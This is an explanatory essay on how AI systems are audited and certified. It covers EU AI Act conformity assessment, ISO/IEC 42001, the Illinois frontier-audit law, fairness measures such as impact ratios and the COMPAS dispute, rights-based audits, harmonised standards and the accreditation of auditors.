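The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to other uses on the list without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The reasons in the preamble seem good grounds for waiting, but much weaker grounds for never requiring an outsider. The Commission also needs evidence that self-assessment is failing, and little will appear if few outsiders examine these systems.

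### When the EU rules start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Union moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the main reasons were delays in the standards and guidance on how to comply, and in setting up the national authorities that would supervise providers. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs without good reason.

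The delay covers the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, but not Article 43, which is in a different part of the Act. The procedure therefore formally exists already, but the requirements it is meant to check do not bind anyone yet. A vendor who claims in 2026 that its hiring tool has "passed the EU conformity assessment" is at best describing a trial run of the procedure.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Lawmakers explained that if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be sold in 2030 without a conformity assessment, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change its design. Most vendors update their software too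 often to benefit for long, though the exemption gives them a reason to call each update minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard from December 2023 for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, name those responsible, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls, such as recording where data came from. The organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has adopted and why it left out the rest.

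ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates. Independent certification bodies do, usually for three years at a time with yearly check-ups. Their auditors read policies, interview staff and sample records to find out whether the routines exist and people follow them. They may sample the file on a particular product, but the certificate covers the management system, not the product.

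Suppose the CV vendor tests its latest version and finds an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, below the four-fifths threshold. The vendor records the figure and discusses it at the appropriate meeting, and a manager accepts the risk in writing. The vendor may face a discrimination lawsuit, but it could still keep its certificate because the standard sets no minimum ratio.

A company can certify one division or group of products and leave out others, so a buyer needs to check that the certificate's scope includes the tool on offer. The statement of applicability is also worth requesting.

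A management certificate has one advantage over a product test. A test result describes one version, which the vendor may replace within weeks, while the certificate is evidence that the vendor has a routine for testing every release for bias. If the vendor follows that routine, it protects applicants whom a single test would not. Buyers can then ask for the results.

Some companies reasonably present ISO/IEC 42001 as preparation for the AI Act, but the standard gives no legal presumption of compliance. The Act has its own requirements for quality management, and European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for those.

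### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after it passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. A briefing from the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the audit requirement as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

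#### Who and what the law covers

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A model that ranked job applicants by race, even a very large number of them, would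 not meet this definition.

Each developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages these risks. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside parties to assess risks. But the law does not set any thresholds itself.

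#### What the auditor has to conclude

A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks. The report, which a lead auditor signs, must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, with recommendations where appropriate. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain the audit's method, and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.

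DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, also reads the audit as limited to the framework section. Besides the framework, that section requires a public report when a developer releases a new model, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor may therefore have to compare what a company told the public with what the company's own tests found. The audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

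The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own rules. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model solves more than 60% of a set of expert tasks. The auditor can find out whether the test took place and whether the score exceeded 60%. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether 20% would have been a safer limit.

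This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer with a vague framework can pass an audit more easily than one with strict, precise rules, and developers can be fined for not following their own frameworks. A developer can also loosen its framework between audits, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

On the other hand, there is no agreed threshold that lawmakers could have written into the statute, and one fixed in 2026 might have been out of date before the first audit. Publication also lets outsiders compare frameworks and criticise the weak ones. Catching broken promises is worthwhile too, because a company under pressure to release a model may well skip a test it sincerely meant to run when it wrote its framework. An audit can detect that, but it is much less useful against a company that promised too little.

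#### What the public sees

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, so readers will have to judge the first reports partly by how much was removed. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and should describe what kind of material it removed and why. Even state officials who request the report are entitled to access "with redactions", although another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

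A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the company may well worry more about bad publicity.

### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

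The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for developers of the most capable models, those that could pose "systemic risk". Developers who sign that chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for such risks, in addition to testing it themselves.

The developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories should also give some outside evaluators free access to the model so that they can still find problems.

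These evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, but they do not certify it. The developer weighs their findings along with its own, decides whether to release the model, and explains the decision in a report to the AI Office. If a company announces that "independent experts tested our model under the EU code", the claim may be true even if those experts were alarmed by what they found. A reader also needs to know what the experts found, which version of the model they tested, and how long they had.

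An evaluator under the code assesses more directly than the Illinois auditor whether a model is dangerous, but has no duty to check whether the company kept its promises. A developer that operates in both places may need both kinds of examination.

### What a good result is worth in law

In the EU, the main legal benefit comes from following a harmonised standard. Once the Official Journal has cited the standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A provider may meet the requirements in another way, but then has to show that its solution is good enough. Berendt and colleagues expect the extra cost and trouble to push most companies towards the standards.

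The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a standard on data quality gives no protection against a complaint about human oversight. The provider takes responsibility for compliance by signing the declaration of conformity, even when a notified body has issued a certificate. Authorities can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The code of practice has less legal force than a standard. The European Union confirmed in July 2026 that such codes give no presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

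The Illinois law does not make a favourable audit a defence. It leaves people's rights under other laws unchanged, so someone harmed by a model could still sue on other grounds. Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of the audit law itself.

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organisations, covers how courts treat audits in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. Under the final text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (2026), the fact that someone audited the system to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not require anyone to commission an audit, and failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make a company liable. The state must also publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

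California's legislature compromised by letting courts decide how much weight to give an audit. That makes the result hard to predict, which weakens a company's incentive to volunteer for one. If a good audit were a complete defence, companies would have a strong reason to commission one, but also to look for the most lenient auditor, and an injured person would lose the case because of an examination they had no part in. If courts had to ignore audits, a careful company would get no credit for paying for a thorough one.

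Suppose rejected applicants sue the CV tool's vendor, and the vendor produces a favourable audit report. How much the report helps the vendor will depend largely on what the audit covered. It could help a great deal if the auditor tested the version used on those applicants, checked for the kind of bias they allege, and ran the test on similar applicants. It should count for very little if the auditor looked only at data security, or at a version that the vendor had replaced before any of the people suing applied.

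## Turning a fundamental right into a claim that can be tested

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age. A judge can apply that prohibition to a particular rejection, but it doesn't specify anything an auditor can measure. To test the CV tool, someone has to translate the right into a requirement, choose a measure and a threshold, and design a test, and each step leaves out part of the right.

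| Step | For the CV tool | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Nobody suffers discrimination because of sex | |
| Requirement | The tool does not put women at a disadvantage when it shortlists | Adverts that put women off applying, and what recruiters do with the shortlist |
| Measure | Women's selection rate divided by men's | Whether the rejected women were better qualified than the men who got through |
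| Threshold | At least 0.8 | The reasons for a gap, and any harm from gaps that pass |
| Test | Run last year's applicants through the current version | Later versions, different applicants, and groups too small to measure |

A certificate usually reports the bottom of this table, while its readers tend to have the top in mind.

Translating the right into a measurable claim is still useful. A rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated anyone else, so she may not suspect discrimination until somebody compares selection rates. A figure also lets another auditor repeat the work and disagree with it. But whoever picks the measure and the threshold has a lot of influence over the result, and in the pymetrics audit that was largely the company.

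### What an impact ratio of 0.73 means

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply to an employer, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 33 of the women (22%). The impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73, which is below the four-fifths guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb. Three more women on the shortlist would have brought the ratio to 0.8, and chance could plausibly explain a gap of this size among so few people.

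A ratio of 0.73 does not prove unlawful discrimination. The figures might, for example, combine two jobs:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Job B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 27 of 135 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 150 (22%) |

Within each job, the tool shortlists men and women at the same rate. The overall gap appears only because most of the women applied for job B, which is harder to get.

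Even a gap within one job can be lawful. Under US law, an employer can defend a criterion by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A hospital hiring surgeons can require surgical training even if fewer women than men have it. An applicant may still win if she can show that the employer refused to adopt another method that would serve its needs with less effect on women.

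A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that there was no discrimination either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written exam at 68% of the White rate. The state then promoted so many of the Black candidates who passed that Black candidates did better overall than White ones. The US Supreme Court still let Black candidates who had failed the exam sue, because the law protects individuals and not just the group as a whole. A CV tool could mark down every applicant who mentions maternity leave and still shortlist enough other women to reach a ratio of 0.85.

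A vendor can also improve the ratio without helping anyone. If it shortlists 55 men instead of 60 and leaves the women's results unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.80. The ratio also depends on which outcome is compared. Among the same 350 people, the tool rejected 70% of the men and 78% of the women, and dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.90, which looks much better.

### How EU law treats the same gap

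EU equality law has no fixed ratio. A neutral-looking rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it objectively, by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. If the tool used an applicant's sex as an input, that would normally be direct discrimination whatever the ratio, which EU law allows only in narrow exceptions.

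The British case of *Seymour-Smith* shows that a ratio alone does not settle whether a rule unlawfully discriminates. Under a rule from 1985, employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that year. The ratio was 0.89, well within the American guideline. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice said that this gap did not look considerable on its face, but that even a smaller one could indicate discrimination if it persisted over a long period. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by a majority that the rule disadvantaged women. It still upheld the rule, because the government had justified it as a way to encourage employers to hire.

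Suppose the CV tool marks down career breaks, which women take more often. The employer might say that it wants people with up-to-date skills, which is a legitimate aim. An auditor can help test whether the penalty serves that aim, for instance by checking whether past recruits with career breaks did worse at the job. The auditor can also measure whether a short skills test would work about as well and reject fewer women. But if the skills test costs more or predicts slightly less well, a judge has to decide how much extra cost or lost accuracy the employer must accept to spare women the disadvantage.

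Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU non-discrimination law depends too much on context for a fixed threshold to capture it. They proposed a standard statistical measure that would give judges consistent evidence and leave the verdict to them. This seems the right division of labour, though employers, who can check a four-fifths ratio before buying a tool, can't know in advance how a court will weigh their reasons.

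### Fairness measures that conflict

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether the tool was right about them. Auditors can compare error rates instead, but there are several kinds, and it is usually impossible to make all of them equal across groups.

Take a tool that flags defendants as likely to reoffend. For any group, the following equation holds:

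FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool failed to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do *not* reoffend whom the tool flagged anyway.

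The equation comes from counting the wrongly flagged people in two ways. In a group of 1,000, the tool correctly flags 1,000 · p · (1−FNR) people. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1−PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the number who do not reoffend, 1,000 · (1−p), gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose the two groups differ only in their base rates, and the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. A flag is then equally reliable in each group, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders.

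| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. If an engineer lowered group A's false positive rate to 17% without missing more reoffenders, the tool would wrongly flag only about 86 people in that group, and 78% of its flags there would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. A judge who read flags the same way for both groups would then underestimate the risk in group A. The conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positive errors.

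#### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict explains how two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same data on COMPAS, the US courts' risk-scoring program. In 2016 ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23% of White defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for Black and White defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants did reoffend.

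Both sets of figures are correct. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the equation above in 2017 to show why they had to diverge. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants in the data reoffended. Because these rates were so far apart and COMPAS's flags were about equally reliable for both groups, COMPAS would have had to miss a much larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones to have equal false positive rates, but it missed a smaller share. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016.

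ProPublica took the point of view of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know her chance of being treated as dangerous. Northpointe took the point of view of a judge who wants to know what a defendant's score means. The data can't settle which question matters more. Another problem is that "reoffended" here means that police arrested and charged someone again. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so is every error rate an auditor calculates from them.

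The choice of measure is therefore a value judgement, and certification doesn't change that. An auditor who certifies that a tool is "fair" because its flags are equally reliable across groups has taken Northpointe's side, perhaps without noticing. It would be more honest to report several measures, name who chose the one that decides whether the tool passes, and explain who bears the errors under that choice. The law can also limit the remedies. Since 1991, US employers have been barred from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, so a vendor can't equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group.

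### Rights without an agreed measure

An auditor can test for discrimination by comparing rates across groups. Other rights have no obvious measure, but parts of them leave records that an auditor can check.

#### Privacy

The AI Act turns part of the right to privacy into procedures. Under Article 26, in the version marked up by Osborne Clarke, police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The request goes to a judge, or to an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed in court. Police don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the data. They must document every search in the police file.

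An auditor could sample 200 searches from those files, count how many had authorisation in time, and check whether the data from refused searches was deleted. But the Act limits each search to what is "strictly necessary" for investigating a specific offence. The files can show that a judge approved a search for a bicycle thief, but not whether the theft justifies comparing a face with those of millions of people. That decision belongs to the judge, or to national legislators, who may set stricter rules.

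The UK's Court of Appeal dealt with both kinds of question in 2020, in a challenge by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The judges found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to point the cameras, a flaw that no accuracy test could have revealed. They also faulted the force for never having satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. That kind of bias can be tested for, as Mansfield's team later did.

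#### Access to a remedy

People need to know about a decision before they can challenge it. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, and TechRound notes that those people can request an explanation if the decision has legal effects. An auditor can check what share of people received the notice, how long complaints took, and how many succeeded.

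The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret. If 3% succeed, the original decisions may nearly all be correct, or the reviewers may be copying them. An auditor can learn more by having independent experts decide a sample of rejected appeals again.

Even that depends on the law being reasonable. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents could appeal when the tax authority demanded back years of payments over small errors. Until 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. An auditor checking the appeals against that reading would have found most rejections correct.

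#### Human oversight

Human oversight is a safeguard for other rights, not a right itself. Deployers must assign it to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Auditors can easily check training records and the time reviewers spend on each case. The rate at which reviewers overrule the system is ambiguous in the same way as the success rate of appeals.

An auditor could run a better test by mixing 50 known false matches into the normal work of police face-search operators and counting how many they reject. This would supply evidence missing from the National Physical Laboratory's test of Cognitec's software, which left out human review.

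Lawmakers and courts have to decide which decisions need a human and how much the human has to contribute. The AI Act forbids police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage. The word "solely" is open to interpretation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule in data protection law. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it, even though they formally make the final choice.

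#### Free expression

An auditor of an online platform can sample posts that the moderation software removed, have speakers of each language review them, and compare how often the removals were wrong. If 4% of the English removals and 15% of the Arabic ones were wrong, the platform has a problem it can fix. But the reviewers apply the platform's own rules, so software that perfectly enforced a ban on criticizing the government would have an error rate of zero. The sample also can't include posts that people were afraid to write.

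In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. He had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. Russian police used facial recognition to identify and find him, and a Russian court fined him. The technology apparently worked, and a more accurate system would only have made such violations easier.

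#### Dignity

Dignity is the hardest to test, partly because the Charter calls it inviolable. Judges can weigh privacy against other interests, but a government can't justify violating dignity by its benefits, however large. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that shooting down the plane would treat its passengers as mere objects, and they did not consider how many lives it would save.

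A threshold makes little sense for a right like this. An auditor can check specific rules lawmakers have adopted to protect it, such as the ban on inferring workers' emotions. Interviews can also help, since warehouse workers know what it is like to have software time their toilet breaks. But an auditor cannot determine from a log whether such timing is degrading.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

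Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to consider all of these rights together, in writing, before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover AI in critical infrastructure. A city council that buys a CV tool has to write an assessment, which an ordinary private employer does not have to do for the same tool.

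The deployer has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and who is likely to be affected. It also has to set out the specific risks of harm to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The list contains no measures or pass marks. Nor does the deployer have to assess whether the use is necessary and proportionate, although the EU's data protection law requires this for the processing of personal data in its own impact assessments. Since July 2026, deployers have been able to copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into this one or refer to them.

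The deployer writes the assessment itself and can rely on an earlier one for a similar case or on one the provider has already done. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or reply to it, and it does not involve an outside auditor. Under the original Act, public authorities also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but the entries for policing, migration and border control leave that summary out.

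Many countries were slow to set up the authorities that would receive these documents. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which runs a widely used guide to the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both their market surveillance and notifying authorities. Twelve had partly done so, and six had designated none. All 27 had identified the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, which can request documents they need for their work. An equality body that suspected a council's CV tool of bias could therefore ask for the assessment. Such requests provide a real outside check, but only when someone suspects a problem.

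The quality of the assessments will probably vary a great deal. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, set out the key elements of a model template well before the official one was due. In December 2025, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide that goes further than Article 27. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), deployers using the guide discuss the severity and likelihood of harm with people who may be affected, and make the results public. A deployer that follows the guide should find problems that a manager filling in a form alone would miss, but the completed form will be enough to comply with the law.

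### Can a technical standard express a right?

This would be easier for companies if a standard specified which measure to use and what score to reach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which it has asked for harmonised standards, including risk management, datasets, logging, human oversight and accuracy. None of the ten is itself a right, but rights are covered through the risks that a provider has to manage, and discrimination is covered partly through the quality of the provider's data.

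The European Commission's review criteria make it difficult for a standard to go much further. The Commission said, in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it checks drafts against an agreed list. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of a company.

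These criteria make sense for a lift or a toy but are harder to apply to a CV tool. If a committee wrote "the impact ratio must be at least 0.8", the test would be reproducible, but the committee would also be interpreting equality law, and wrongly, since EU law has no such number. If it wrote instead "any disadvantage must be proportionate", it would repeat the law and leave the provider to decide what it means. Human oversight is also hard to test, because whether a reviewer dares to overrule the software depends largely on her employer, not on the product.

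#### The drafts

The drafts seem to deal with this mainly by specifying procedures. According to ETUC, the European trade union confederation, the draft on risk management covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and explicitly addresses vulnerable people. It sets out methods for deciding whether a provider's safeguards achieve "an acceptable level of risk". Engineers can use a long record of accidents to decide what risk is acceptable for a machine guard, but there is no comparable record for deciding how many wrongly rejected women are acceptable. Many people would also object to setting such a number.

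The draft on bias defines concepts and measures for bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. It may therefore not cover a deliberate preference, such as one for applicants with unbroken careers, although an EU judge would want the employer to justify such a rule.

| Standard | Subject | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system | Adopted in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
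| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including risks to rights | Draft finished in December 2025, standard still in development |
| prEN 18283 | Unintended bias | Drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by mid-June |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft on sale since July |

The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 was the first standard written for the AI Act. Its draft initially failed to win enough support from national members in a consultation that closed in January, and it drew 1,288 comments. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, still lists risk management among the unfinished standards.

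In February, the logging draft's title also included transparency and human oversight, but the version listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) is titled only "Logging". The drafters may have moved the other two subjects to a separate document, but the one that remains is by far the easiest to test, since a system either records an event or does not.

The rush to finish the standards has added to the difficulty. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. Consensus matters more for rights than for file formats,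 because a committee's choices about rights get much of their authority from broad agreement.

#### Who should make the choices

Critics object to the committee's role as much as to its drafts. The European Ombudsman noted that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect rights, as well as technical ones. Berendt and colleagues cite the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who called standardisation "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". They also cite the lawyer Martin Ebers, who objects that the EU's Court of Justice does not review whether harmonised standards are valid.

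The Commission responds that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that parliamentarians and member states can formally object afterwards, though the Commission decides how to handle the objection. It considers industry's central role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users. It also points to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and cautions that the sample may not be representative.

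Outsiders can't easily check participants' affiliations, because the committee's rules keep them confidential and the Commission says it does not hold them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

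Some people who represent the public are more positive. ANEC, which speaks for consumers in European standardisation, helped write EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the standard with turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". That is a fair claim for a standard on quality management, because a vendor that has to keep records of its bias tests is easier to hold to account than one that keeps none.

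If the standards neglect rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", provided that it has cited no standard on the subject and expects to cite none soon. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. With common specifications, the choices would be made by officials who answer, at least indirectly, to elected politicians, but those officials would face the same problem of writing down a number that the law does not contain.

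Even without such a number, a standard could require every provider of hiring tools to report selection rates for each job and group, report error rates where they can be measured, and name the less harmful alternatives it tried. A court would then have much better evidence for deciding whether a gap between groups is justified, but until a court decides, the provider chooses what gap to accept.

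## Deciding who is qualified to audit

EU equality law sets no fixed threshold for bias in a CV-screening tool, so an audit's result depends heavily on the auditor's judgement. In most places, though, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. Suppose the tool's vendor receives bids from a large accounting firm, two machine-learning engineers who have just started a business, and a law school's employment clinic. The vendor may struggle to tell which bidder would notice a biased model, and rejected applicants, who have the most reason to care, have no say in the choice.

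There are four main ways to admit auditors.

| Route | What the applicant must show | Who checks | How admission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation against a standard | Competent staff, sound procedures and impartiality, in a stated field | A national accreditation body | The accreditation body suspends or withdraws it |
| Designation by a state | That it meets criteria in a law or an agency's rules | A public authority | The authority suspends or ends it |
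| Open register | Business details and a description of its methods | Usually nobody, unless someone complains | The agency removes the auditor |
| Free choice by the auditee | Whatever the auditee asks for | The auditee | The auditee hires someone else |

A government can combine methods of deciding who is qualified to audit. The EU uses accreditation followed by designation, and California has passed one law on designation and another on a register.

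### Free choice by the auditee

New York City's rules on hiring tools require an independent auditor but don't require any knowledge of statistics, employment law or AI. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a stricter formal standard, requiring auditors of very large platforms to have proven expertise in risk management and technical competence. But the platform picks the auditor, and no authority has to approve the choice first. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies. Unless a later document does, whoever hires the assessors will decide.

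Letting companies choose any auditor costs the state nothing and admits people with new methods. The academics who audited pymetrics in 2020 had no register of AI auditors to join, and they probed more deeply than many licensed professionals might have.

Defenders of private auditing also argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if its failures come to light. Enron's investors learned that the accounts were false when the company restated several years of earnings, weeks before it went bankrupt. By contrast, an applicant rejected by a biased tool usually gets a rejection email and never finds out that an auditor missed something.

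### From accreditor to notified body

An assessor that wants to certify biometric systems under the EU's AI Act can start with accreditation, which is optional. Each EU country has one national accreditation body. The assessor applies for a defined scope, and the accreditation body examines the assessor's procedures, impartiality and staff qualifications, normally watches its staff at work, and returns for regular checks.

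The assessor then applies to the notifying authority, the public body that designates assessors, in the country where it is established. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* lists what the assessor must show, including independence, confidentiality, insurance, adequate resources and technical competence. An accreditation certificate can serve as evidence for much of this. The assessor may subcontract some tasks if the subcontractor meets the same requirements and the authority knows about the arrangement.

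If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the assessor is accredited, and two months if it relied on other documents. The assessor can work as a notified body only after that period. The Commission gives it an identification number and adds it to a public list.

The notifying authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation, and the Commission can step in if a member state fails to act. Existing certificates can stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

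#### DEKRA and BSI

In March 2026 the Dutch accreditation council accredited two companies for this work. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the Act. BSI (2026), Britain's standards and certification company, followed on 24 March with a temporary accreditation, and its announcement gives no end date. Both accreditations cover systems that identify people at a distance, infer emotions, or sort people by physical or behavioural traits.

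DEKRA described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", which is easy to misread as meaning that it is a notified body. Neither announcement mentions notification, and a biometric provider that needs a notified body can't use a company as one until the company has completed that step.

The accreditation scope for emotion recognition is odd, given EU lawmakers' doubts about the science. An accreditation council can check that an assessor follows its procedures and employs suitable people, but it can't supply a valid test if none exists. A good assessor could still refuse to certify any vendor that lacks evidence that its product works.

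DEKRA also urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, a deadline that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later postponed. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that BSI had added schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. A buyer who receives a BSI certificate for a biometric product should therefore ask which scheme it belongs to and whether it is the certificate the Act requires.

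#### Countries without a notifying authority

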